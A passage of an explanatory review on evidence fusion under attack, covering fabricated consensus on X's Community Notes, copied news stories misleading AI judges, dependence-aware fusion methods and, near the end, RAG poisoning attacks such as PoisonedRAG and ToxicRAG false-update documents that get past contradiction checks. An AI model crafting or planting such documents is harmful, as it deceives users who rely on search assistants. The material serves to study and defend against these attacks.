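| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7 per cent, but the 7.0 per cent figure is better supported because the simulated accounts did reach the viewpoints it requires. The accounts' exact viewpoints mattered little. When the researchers randomly shifted each one by up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one more rating in 99 per cent of cases.

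As in the radon survey, the decisions easiest to change were those already near the threshold. Many of the vulnerable notes started between 0.2 and 0.4, and none came from the group rated Not Helpful. A low score does not mean a note is false, since an accurate note that only one camp likes can score 0.28. The percentages therefore measure how many notes could cross the threshold, which may differ from how many false notes could.

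The calculation assumes that nobody else rates the note during or after the attack. In practice, a note that becomes public attracts more ratings, and honest raters may lower its score again. However, the researchers chose the extra ratings one at a time, and a search over whole combinations might find a smaller set. They also found that a few ratings could bring the scores of many public notes back below 0.40.

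### When a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues proved that, because of the same line fit, a Not Helpful rating can increase a note's quality score. Take the 100 people at −0.5 whose Helpful ratings gave a note a quality of 0.28. The best line rose toward the left, so it predicted even stronger support at −1. If ten people at −1 then rate the note Not Helpful, their ratings pull the left end of the line down. The line pivots until it is almost flat, and its height at zero, which is the note's quality, rises to 0.50. If the same ten people had rated the note Helpful, the quality would have reached only about 0.32.

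Nobody near the centre or on the other side has rated this note, so its score is a guess about their views, made by extending a trend among raters on one side. The effect occurs only when the existing raters have similar viewpoints and a new rater is further out in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues consider such cases rare and call the property arguably undesirable. X would not display this note anyway, because a separate rule requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of zero.

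### What an attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues also estimated the cost of moving one note:

cost = model training + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of a rating)

Training a model to estimate where notes stand costs almost nothing. An account costs about $3 a month, the price of a cheap prepaid phone plan, and a rating costs 5 cents, the pay for ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings from ten accounts would therefore cost about $30.50 for one month.

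This estimate is probably too low for a first attack. The formula includes only one month of phone service, but an account must be six months old, and keeping ten numbers for six months would cost 180 dollars. It also omits the earlier ratings each account needs to build a history. At 5 cents per rating, 100 ratings from each of the ten accounts would add 50 dollars. An attacker who reused the accounts could spread these costs over many notes, but would also make the group easier to detect. Even a few hundred dollars would be little for a government or a political campaign. The estimate is most useful for showing that accounts are the main expense, so a defence can raise the price of an attack by making accounts more expensive to get.

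### Biased and hostile raters

A fabricated consensus needs few accounts because it targets one note at a time. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how a larger hostile group could affect the whole programme. They couldn't use real data to measure how often the algorithm is wrong, because nobody knows each note's true quality, so they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known qualities and viewpoints. They generated about 1.84 million ratings, matching X's distributions of ratings per note and per rater, and ran them through X's open-source algorithm.

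The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. It usually left more than 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished, and more than 80 per cent when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of the notes it published were unhelpful. Sparse data seem to explain much of this. In a smaller test in which all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones.

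Truong and colleagues then made some raters hostile. In one version, each hostile rater marked down any note good enough to publish, without coordinating with the others. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. In another version, the hostile raters marked down good notes from one side only. When they made up about 20 per cent of raters, they suppressed all of those notes and left the other side's almost untouched. The share needed to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes ranged from 5 to 19 per cent, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other.

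X's algorithm tries to filter out hostile raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. When hostile raters did not coordinate, the filter removed most of them until they reached about 12 per cent of the total. Above that share, they shifted the outcome enough that their ratings matched it. A slow GPS drift gets past a car's gate in the same way. When hostile raters coordinated, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

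The simulation gives hostile raters an advantage, since they always know which notes deserve publication. The group would also have to be large, since 12 per cent of everyone who has ever rated a note on X is about 156,000 accounts. However, this count may overstate the effort, because activity is very uneven. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of raters supply 80 per cent of the ratings, and that the most active people are more polarised than the rest. When they reran X's algorithm without some of these people, the set of public notes changed substantially, and the fate of a note often depended on a few dozen accounts. This suggests that a small, very active group could have more influence than its numbers imply, though it does not show that those people were dishonest.

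Some evidence of organised rating comes from X itself. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, reported in Columbia Journalism Review that an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note refuting the claim gained Helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate the note Not Helpful, and about a day later the note lost its Helpful status. The Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals by Shadow of Ezra's channel and one other.

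The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but the note might have lost its status anyway. The case also differs from a fabricated consensus, because the subscribers acted openly and probably shared a viewpoint. None of these studies documents a group on X that built up opposing rating histories to fake agreement.

### Asking a sample of raters

In the attack that Selvam and colleagues studied, the accounts can choose to rate the note they want to influence. The researchers' main defence takes away that choice. X lets contributors rate any note they see, but it also asks them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". X now calculates a second quality score from these solicited ratings alone. If it differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not show the note as Helpful.

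If X asks a random 1 per cent of contributors to rate a note, an attacker needs about 100 accounts for each one that X selects. Getting ten ratings into the sample would take about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, raising the estimated cost from 30 dollars to about 3,000. The protection also improves as the programme grows. If X asks 1,000 people about each note, it selects one contributor in 100 when there are 100,000 and one in 1,000 when there are a million, so the attacker needs ten times as many accounts while honest contributors do no extra work.

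The hundredfold increase comes from the cost model, and Selvam and colleagues do not report how well the deployed filter has worked. The filter depends on X, not the contributor, choosing who rates which note, and on who responds. If 10 per cent of honest contributors and all hostile accounts respond, a hostile group with 1 per cent of the accounts will supply about 9 per cent of the solicited ratings.

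X has other safeguards that the study left out. It looks for accounts that often rate the same notes together, and can drop their ratings or recalculate scores without them. It also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and delays the note until it has more ratings if the new score is too low. Both checks work best against an attacker who reuses accounts. The requirement for four Helpful ratings from each side gives less protection, because a fabricated consensus already includes accounts on both sides.

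### What stronger protection would cost

Most other ways of making attacks harder to carry out would also make the programme slower, less open or more difficult to join. Selvam and colleagues considered several of them.

| Change | Effect on an attacker | Cost to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Stop publishing code and ratings | Viewpoints become harder to estimate | Outsiders can no longer check or improve the algorithm |
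| Stricter identity checks | Accounts cost more | Some honest volunteers can't join, and may lose the anonymity that protects them from retaliation |
| Tests that block automated rating | Each rating takes more work | Honest people rate less, so notes appear later |
| A higher threshold or more required ratings | An attack needs more accounts | Fewer good notes appear, and they appear later |
| Several numbers for each viewpoint | Accounts must seem to differ in more ways | The algorithm may reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or tone |

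Delay is a serious problem because false posts spread quickly. Truong and colleagues cite an average wait of 26 hours for the 8.3 per cent of notes that reach Helpful status. By then, most people who will see the post have probably seen it.

Goyal and colleagues propose a change that might improve both speed and security. Their model weights each rater by how well their past ratings, after subtracting the effect of viewpoint, match the estimated quality of notes. A person who rates at random or only by political side gradually loses influence. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election, the model needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. This test measured each model's accuracy against its own later estimates, so it would not reveal a model that settled quickly on the wrong answer. But the new model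 was also more accurate on simulated data, where the true quality of the notes was known.

They then simulated 100 groups of raters from one side that gave the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the other side. Compared with the standard model, the weights reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8 to 39 per cent, depending on group size. The attacks still lowered the scores, partly because the hostile raters started with good records.

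Such weights may be less effective against a fabricated consensus. The accounts that Selvam and colleagues simulated rated old notes much as honest people would, so they would probably have earned normal weights. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could rate honestly to build influence and then use it on a few chosen notes. New raters also start with full weight in their model. Starting them at zero would make attacks harder, but notes would wait longer for enough ratings from people with an established record.

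## News reports: repeated claims assumed to be separate confirmations

People usually believe a claim more readily when five newspapers print it than when one does. This makes sense if each newspaper checked the claim, but often all five printed the same story from a news agency. Journalists account for this by requiring two independent sources of information for a story, however many outlets have published it. A reader or a program that sees only the finished articles can easily count each outlet as a separate source.

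*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copying is among news outlets. The study searched 200,000 English-language articles, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019, for articles from different outlets whose openings shared most of their five-word sequences. It found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the archive and many matching articles fell outside it.

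The researchers also labelled 150 of the matched pairs. In 27, the articles shared only standard text such as login notices, though removing such text from the whole sample left the figure at 18.9 per cent. Another 52 pairs carried the same agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and 8 reproduced the same press release. An adversary can exploit these ordinary publishing practices. Faking agreement on Community Notes requires building the accounts, whereas a false claim in a press release or an agency story may gain dozens of apparent confirmations from honest outlets.

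### How AI judges respond to copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies as separate confirmations. Each model read some reports of a claim and judged whether the claim was true. A model in this role might, for instance, decide which news another model should learn from. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are fairly small models that they ran themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which are larger models from Google.

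The test used 80 false claims about invented people, so the judges had almost no evidence except the reports. Without any report, no judge accepted more than 1 per cent of the claims. The table shows how many they accepted when one or more invented outlets reported the claim.

| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
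|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

A judge that gave copies no weight would accept about as many claims with three copies as with one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted far more with three copies, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference to either. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68 per cent of the claims with a single report but accepted 96 per cent with three copies, so having to choose between true and false does not fully explain its mistake.

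Acceptance depended on the number of outlet names as well as the number of reports. When all three copies were attributed to one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent. This sensitivity to outlet names gives little protection, because an adversary can invent outlets as easily as copies. The study does not fully explain why both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length does not explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93 per cent when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

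Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so an adversary would hardly need copies to deceive it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to treating copies correctly. It accepted 64 per cent of false claims with one report and 76 per cent with three, an increase that was not statistically significant. The note should have made the three reports count as one, which would have left acceptance at about 64 per cent. With the note, however, Pro accepted no false claims, and it also rejected every true claim about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

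An adversary could exploit that reaction to suppress true news. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Pro's acceptance fell from 100 to 36 per cent. But adding a false note that three copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance by any of the four judges.

When false claims contradicted something the judge, phi4, probably knew, it accepted 7 per cent of them without any report and 24 per cent with three copies of a report. Repetition still increased acceptance, but much less than it did for claims about an unknown person.

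### Removing copies before the judge reads them

If a judge can't discount copies, the system can remove them first. Metales and colleagues grouped reports that appeared to copy one another into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report in each chain. But copies can be hard to recognise. Their text comparison linked 92 per cent of reprints that the researchers had shortened and lightly edited, as a local newspaper might, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded.

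They therefore added a test based on content. A reworded article usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to include new ones. The test classifies a later report as a copy if fewer than 40 per cent of its names, figures and quotations are new. It caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites, and 74 per cent when phi4 also invented details to make the copy look like original reporting. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

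To try both tests together, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles. They planted each false claim either in a group of copied articles, usually ten or more, or through two colluding outlets that agreed on the claim without copying each other. The table shows the share of claims that two judges accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one report per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one report per chain |
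|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The result for reprints, unlike those for reworded copies, is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same text comparison to find the groups of reprinted articles. The share of true claims that Llama 3.2 accepted fell by ten percentage points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

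Removing copies did not help against collusion, which involved no copies. A simpler rule, which accepted any claim found in at least two chains without asking a judge, did worse. It accepted 99 per cent of the lies spread by collusion but only half of the true claims, because many true stories had a single source.

A missed copy is harmful because it looks like a second source. In a separate check, the content test missed 6 per cent of phi4's plain rewrites. If the misses were independent, 46 per cent of groups of ten rewrites would contain at least one. Only 15 per cent of the 20 groups did, because the misses were concentrated in rewrites of a few articles. An adversary who could identify those articles would presumably use them.

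The content test also works poorly on ordinary journalism. When reporters rewrite an agency story, they usually add names and figures of their own, and the test recognised only 17 per cent of such articles as sharing a source. These articles mix copied and original reporting, so a system that can only keep or discard them will give them too much or too little weight.

### How many independent reports a group is worth

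*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems might be conscious, cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys another copy to check it. Two newspapers that rely on the same agency report are slightly better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker evidence than two newspapers that investigated separately. A statistical formula gives the size of the difference.

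Suppose k reporters each estimate the size of a crowd. Each estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two reporters have correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of their average is

v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent estimates would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the group is worth:

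n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more reports hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Here that limit is two, and even a thousand reports would not reach it.

The formula is exact when errors are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation, but it is an approximation for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65 per cent of the time and with a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88.

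Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, explains where the correlation comes from when several people or programs read the same document. Say that a police statement gives the crowd size with an error of variance σ², and that each reporter who reads it adds a separate error of variance ν². Then

ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Averaging over more reporters can reduce the errors they make in reading the statement, but not the error in the statement itself. If they all copy the number exactly, ν² is zero and ρ is 1, so their reports together provide no more information than one report. Rewriting or summarising the statement cannot add information about the crowd unless the writer brings it from elsewhere. A language model might do so by drawing on its training.

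Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated the revenue of fictional companies from the figures in somewhat inaccurate memos. The model read each memo up to 32 times, and a fusion rule combined its estimates as though each came from a separate memo. The rule's 95 per cent intervals should have contained the true revenue about 95 per cent of the time. They did so in 94.0 per cent of 300 cases with one reading, but in only 26.3 per cent with 32 readings of the same memo.

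A comparison confirmed that the shared memo was the problem. The intervals contained the truth 40 per cent of the time with 16 readings of one memo, but 92.7 per cent of the time with one reading of each of 16 memos. A rule that allowed for the shared memo did much better, but its coverage still fell to 85 per cent at worst because it assumed that the model's reading mistakes were independent. The model tended to repeat its mistakes, which had a correlation of about 0.72. Allowing for this as well brought coverage to between 94 and 95.3 per cent for every number of readings. Together, these estimates imply that 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent reports.

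A newsroom that asks several AI models to check a story has a similar problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if the judges were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when they agreed unanimously. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which people, too, systematically double counted information from a common source.

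### Why report content cannot settle the question

To use the formula, a fusion system needs the value of ρ. Bara proved that it is impossible, in general, to work out this value from the reports.

The proof needs only two reports. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each of two outlets is right 70 per cent of the time. Both report that it is true. If the second outlet copied the first, its report adds nothing, and the probability that the claim is true is 0.70. If the outlets investigated independently, the probability is

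0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

The system receives the same two reports in both cases, so it gives the same probability in both. The correct probabilities are 0.70 and 0.845, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the cases, even if it has the exact reliability of each outlet.

Bara calls a report that adds no information to those already received an epistemic Sybil. The name comes from the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant pretends to be many. In mathematical terms, if Θ is the truth, R the reports already received and Z the new one, the condition is

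I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I measures how much Z reveals about Θ to somebody who already knows R. The definition does not mention wording. A report can be an epistemic Sybil even if its language and arguments are entirely new.

Real articles contain more than a yes or a no, and Bara accepts that similar wording can be evidence of copying. The proof rules out only a test that works in every case. A system could also use past rates of copying between outlets to choose a probability between 0.70 and 0.845 that is right on average. But an adversary can change how often copying occurs, just as spammers changed what an innocent word indicated about an email.

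A similarity test can fail badly. In a further experiment, Bara took four estimates of a company's revenue and replaced the explanation attached to each with stock text, leaving the estimates unchanged. A program then grouped reports with similar explanations and counted the groups. Making the explanations look different raised the average count by 1.4, while increasing the number of underlying memos from one to four raised it by only 0.04. Bara designed this as an artificial stress test, so it doesn't show how often such programs fail in practice, but any adversary with a language model could make the same change to the text.

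### Detecting copies through shared errors

Teachers who suspect cheating look for identical wrong answers, because good students often give the same right answers. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) applies this idea to websites that list facts. There is usually one true value and many possible false ones, so independent sites seldom share a false value, and shared false values suggest copying.

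Let A₁ and A₂ be the probabilities that two sites are right about a given fact, let n be the number of possible false values, and let c be the probability that a copier copies any particular value. If the sites are independent, they give the same false value with probability

(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

If the second copies from the first, the probability is

c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

If two sites are each right 80 per cent of the time, there are ten possible false values and c is 0.8, the probability of a shared error is 0.004 if the sites are independent and 0.161 if one copies the other. The likelihood ratio in favour of copying is therefore about 40 for a shared error, compared with 1.2 for a shared true value and 0.2 for a disagreement. Three shared errors are as strong a sign of copying as about 60 shared true values.

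Using this requires knowing which values are false, but identifying them requires knowing which sites copied. Dong and colleagues start with rough guesses, then repeatedly re-estimate the copying, the true values and each site's accuracy until the results stop changing. A likely copier keeps part of its vote because it may have found some values itself. If the estimated probability that a site copies from another is 0.9, and c is 0.8, the site's vote counts as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28.

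They tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer-science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote among the shops was right for 71 of the 100. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy raised it to 87. The best version, which treated similar spellings as partial agreement, was right for 89. The shops that others seemed to copy most were not especially reliable. A vote among the top ten was right for only 58.

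Careless copying among the bookshops gave the method many shared mistakes to use as evidence, but a deliberate campaign may produce only one. If outlets report honestly on everything else and share a single lie, that lie is strong evidence of copying only if the method classifies it as false. If most outlets print the lie, the system may classify it as true, and the likelihood ratio is then 1.2 instead of 40. Dong and colleagues consider copying from the first round partly to stop a much-copied source from dominating in this way, but this helps most when the copiers also share other mistakes.

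Sources can also depend on one another without any copying. In *Fusing Data with Correlations*, Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2014) studied programs that extract facts from web pages, which can make the same mistakes because they follow similar rules. They point out that looking for shared errors works poorly when the sources agree mainly on true facts. They instead compare how often a group of sources all report a true fact with how often they would if they were independent. In one example, three programs all found the same half of the true facts, compared with about 30 per cent expected from independent programs. The exact calculation for every combination of sources grows exponentially with the number of sources, so they also offer approximations.

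### Covariance intersection

A fusion system can combine two sources without knowing how they depend on each other if it uses a rule that is safe for any dependence. Covariance intersection is one such rule for numerical estimates. Engineers use it for networks of robots and sensors, but it could also combine two reports of a crowd's size or a ship's position.

Let the two estimates be a and b, with error covariances A and B. (For a single number, the covariance is just the variance.) If the errors are independent, the usual rule adds the inverses, so that the covariance P of the combined estimate satisfies P⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

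P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

combined estimate = P × [ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1, and the system usually chooses the value that makes P smallest. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in which two estimates of one number each have variance 1. The usual rule would give a combined variance of 1/2, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1, which is the correct value if the second estimate is a copy of the first.

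The usual rule does the most damage when sources repeat each other's conclusions. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two robots that take turns sending each other their latest estimate, which the receiver combines with its own. If both start with a variance of 1 and make no new measurements, the usual rule would reduce the claimed variance to 1/144 after ten exchanges. Newspapers that take turns citing one another could make a rumour look more certain in the same way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots, where possible, exchange only the new information in their measurements, because it is closer to independent. A newspaper does something similar when it separates what its own reporters found from what other outlets have published.

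Covariance intersection can still benefit from a second source if each source is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one report of a ship's position has a variance of 1 east to west and 4 north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined variance is 1.6 in each direction. If the reports were known to be independent, it would be 0.8, so guarding against dependence that may not exist halves the available precision.

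*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that if neither input's error is understated, the combined estimate's error won't be either, whatever the correlation between the inputs. An honest copy meets this condition, but a Byzantine source can violate it. For a single number, the value of ω that minimizes P gives all the weight to the source that claims the smaller variance. An adversary who sends a false number with a smaller claimed variance would therefore completely replace the honest estimate. The rule protects against double counting, but the system still needs separate grounds for trusting each source's claimed accuracy.

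### Provenance records

Provenance, the record of where a report came from, can settle cases that the report's text can't. If the record shows that an article derives only from reports the system has already counted, and that its writer added nothing, the system can safely ignore it. News articles often carry some of this information. Metales and colleagues suggest using agency credits, outlet ownership and publication time, since copies may follow the original within hours.

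Records can show that two reports share an origin more reliably than they can show that the reports are independent. Bara notes that two separate data sets may describe the same group of people, and that two documents may depend on a third that nobody recorded. If independent reports get more weight, an adversary also has a reason to hide a common origin. Some honest sources also have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a journalist may want to prove that two informants are different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptographic methods might eventually allow this.

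Even a correct record helps only if the judge uses it properly. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave AI models medical papers, some of which reported the same clinical trial. In each of three sets of papers, GPT-5.5 picked out the report with independent evidence in all ten attempts. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it gave too much credit to the second report of the same trial in all five attempts. In a later test, an instruction to group the papers by study reduced this mistake from four in five attempts to none. The attempts were few, but the gap between recognising a shared trial and allowing for it was consistent.

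The format of the record can also affect how many false claims a model accepts. When Metales and colleagues replaced the note about a shared source with a plain table listing each report's origin, the share of false claims accepted fell from 79 to 49 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 74 to 42 per cent for Llama 3.2. The table had no significant effect on phi4.

An adversary may be able to forge a report's stated source as well as write the report. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, across more than ten million trials with twelve models, that the stated source of an answer affected how far a model moved towards it, separately from how plausible the model already rated the answer. Provenance records therefore need protection against forgery, particularly where strangers can add documents to the collection an AI assistant searches.

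### Counting each source once

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to count each source once. Shao and colleagues measured when this helps, using problems simple enough to have an exact answer. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issued three reports. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. The researchers varied only the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0, the three reports erred independently, like three reporters at one newspaper who each interviewed different witnesses. At 1, the three reports always agreed, so the second and third added no information.

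Before asking any AI model, they calculated how far each way of counting would be from the correct probability. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the probability each way of counting gives and the correct one.

| Correlation within a source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Error from counting every report | Error from counting one report per source |
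|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0 |

Counting each source once protects against copying, but it hurts results most when there is no copying. On these problems, it became the better choice at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

The researchers then gave 2,976 such problems to four AI models, with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were, how strongly they depended on one another and which source each came from. With this information, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability without the instruction. Adding it made no difference when the reports were copies, but made both models worse by 0.044 when the reports were independent, because they followed it perfectly and so ignored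 each source's later reports.

Claude Haiku 5.5 had been giving too much weight to agreement within a source. When three agreeing reports were fully correlated, it counted them as nearly three independent reports instead of one. The instruction reduced its error by 0.030 in that case but increased it by 0.030 when the reports were independent.

GPT-6 Luna was an exception. The instruction reduced its error by 0.014 when the reports were independent, even though counting once is the wrong rule in that case. Luna's answers had been too close to its starting probability, and the instruction moved them in a useful direction, though they rarely matched the answer the rule required. When the reports were copies, the instruction had no clear effect. Whether to use the instruction therefore depends on the model's mistakes as well as on whether the reports are independent or copied.

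Less strict versions add less error. Taking the majority view of each source's three reports, instead of its earliest one, reduces the calculated error for independent reports from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues also tried a note explaining that copies add no information but that different reports from the same source may. The note never increased any of the four models' average error by more than 0.0002, but it was also less useful against full copying, where it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003.

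News readers seldom have the information that these prompts supplied. With full information, Opus and Sol both matched the correct probability in all 998 problems. In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers described the dependence in words, without the exact parameters, and Opus matched the correct probability in only 319 problems and Sol in 435. Reasoning well about dependence is therefore not enough without knowing how strong it is.

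The instruction also counts only the first report to arrive from each source. If an agency sends out a false story and corrects it an hour later, a judge following the instruction will keep the false story and ignore the correction. Shao and colleagues leave the case of an adversary who controls the order of reports to future work.

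## AI search assistants: retrieved documents assumed to be a fair sample

AI assistants often look up documents before answering a question, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model's own knowledge stops at the end of its training, and RAG lets it use newer material or a company's private files. RAG also makes the assistant a fusion system, because it combines a few retrieved documents with what the model learned in training.

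### How an assistant chooses its evidence

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, set out the standard procedure. Before any question arrives, a program called an encoder turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The assistant then answers a question Q in four steps:

1. The encoder turns Q into a list of numbers too.
2. The retriever gives each document T a similarity score S(Q, T), commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
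3. It keeps the k documents with the highest scores, often five or ten.
4. The language model receives the question and these k documents, and writes the answer.

None of these steps checks whether a document is true. The system treats similarity to the question as a sign of reliability, and the k retrieved documents as all the evidence. An adversary can exploit both assumptions by writing a document that resembles the question more closely than honest documents do. For example, *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) used a collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, from which a basic assistant retrieved ten. One planted passage made up less than a millionth of the collection but a tenth of the evidence given to the model.

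Models can rely heavily on retrieved text. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice exam questions. It answered 42.3 per cent correctly from memory and 98.6 per cent with accurate reference documents, but only 27 per cent when the documents contained plausible errors. A language model wrote the documents from the exam questions themselves, so an ordinary collection would help less. The drop from 42.3 to 27 per cent is better evidence of this reliance, because it means the model followed the documents even on questions it could have answered alone.

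### From five planted documents to one

Research on planted documents largely starts from PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues described in 2024. For each target question, they added five texts to a large collection. One part of each text made it similar to the question, and another part stated a false answer. The assistant gave the false answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Korn points out that the assistant retrieved only five documents, so the planted ones could fill every place. The experiment therefore tested whether a model repeats a false answer when all the retrieved documents agree on it, which is easier for an attacker to achieve than when accurate documents contradict it.

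With fewer planted documents, the same method does much worse. When Lu and colleagues allowed it one document per question, it succeeded 22 to 46 per cent of the time. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) used an assistant that retrieved 50 documents, and success rose from 0 per cent with one planted document to 66 per cent with five. Newer attacks make up for having fewer documents with a more persuasive story.

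### False updates

A ToxicRAG document acknowledges the known answer, describes invented events that supposedly made it obsolete, and attributes a new answer to several authorities. In the paper's example, the question is who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The document acknowledges that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise, but claims that newly catalogued contracts corrected an old error and that film archives now credit Hugh Grant.

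Likelihood ratios suggest why a claimed correction can work better than a flat contradiction. Suppose the assistant also retrieves nine genuine documents that name Greg Wise. These would be very improbable if everyone had always credited Hugh Grant, so they count heavily against that hypothesis. But if the rival hypothesis is that archives corrected the record last month, older documents would name Greg Wise whether or not the correction happened, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The only remaining obstacle to the false answer is the low prior probability of such a correction.

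With one document per question, ToxicRAG succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Its success rate was 74 to 80 per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two documents, and 61 to 63 per cent on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions. The four target models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The collections were also tiny, which probably inflates the first two results. The Natural Questions collection had at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, and planted documents made up nearly half of what the assistant retrieved. The MS MARCO collection had 9,139 genuine passages, so its result is the most realistic of the three. ToxicRAG beat the best earlier method by at most four percentage points on MS MARCO.

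Some assistants now check for contradictions before they answer. One design, AstuteRAG, prompts the model for relevant information from its training, groups that information with the retrieved documents that agree with it, and relies on the group that seems most trustworthy. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false update could get past such checks. A false report that the head of a company recently retired does not contradict the assistant's other information, as a simple denial that the person runs the company would.

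The researchers planted one such document for each of 300 questions and compared the results with those of three earlier attacks. They tested 45 combinations of five models, three ways of resolving conflicts and three sets of questions, and the false update had the highest success rate in 35 of them. The table shows its results on Natural Questions, where an answer that treated both the true and the false answer as plausible counted as a success for the attacker.

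| Model | Attack success, basic RAG | Attack success, AstuteRAG | Accuracy without attack, basic RAG | Accuracy without attack, AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 11% | 77% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% | 19% | 60% | 89% |
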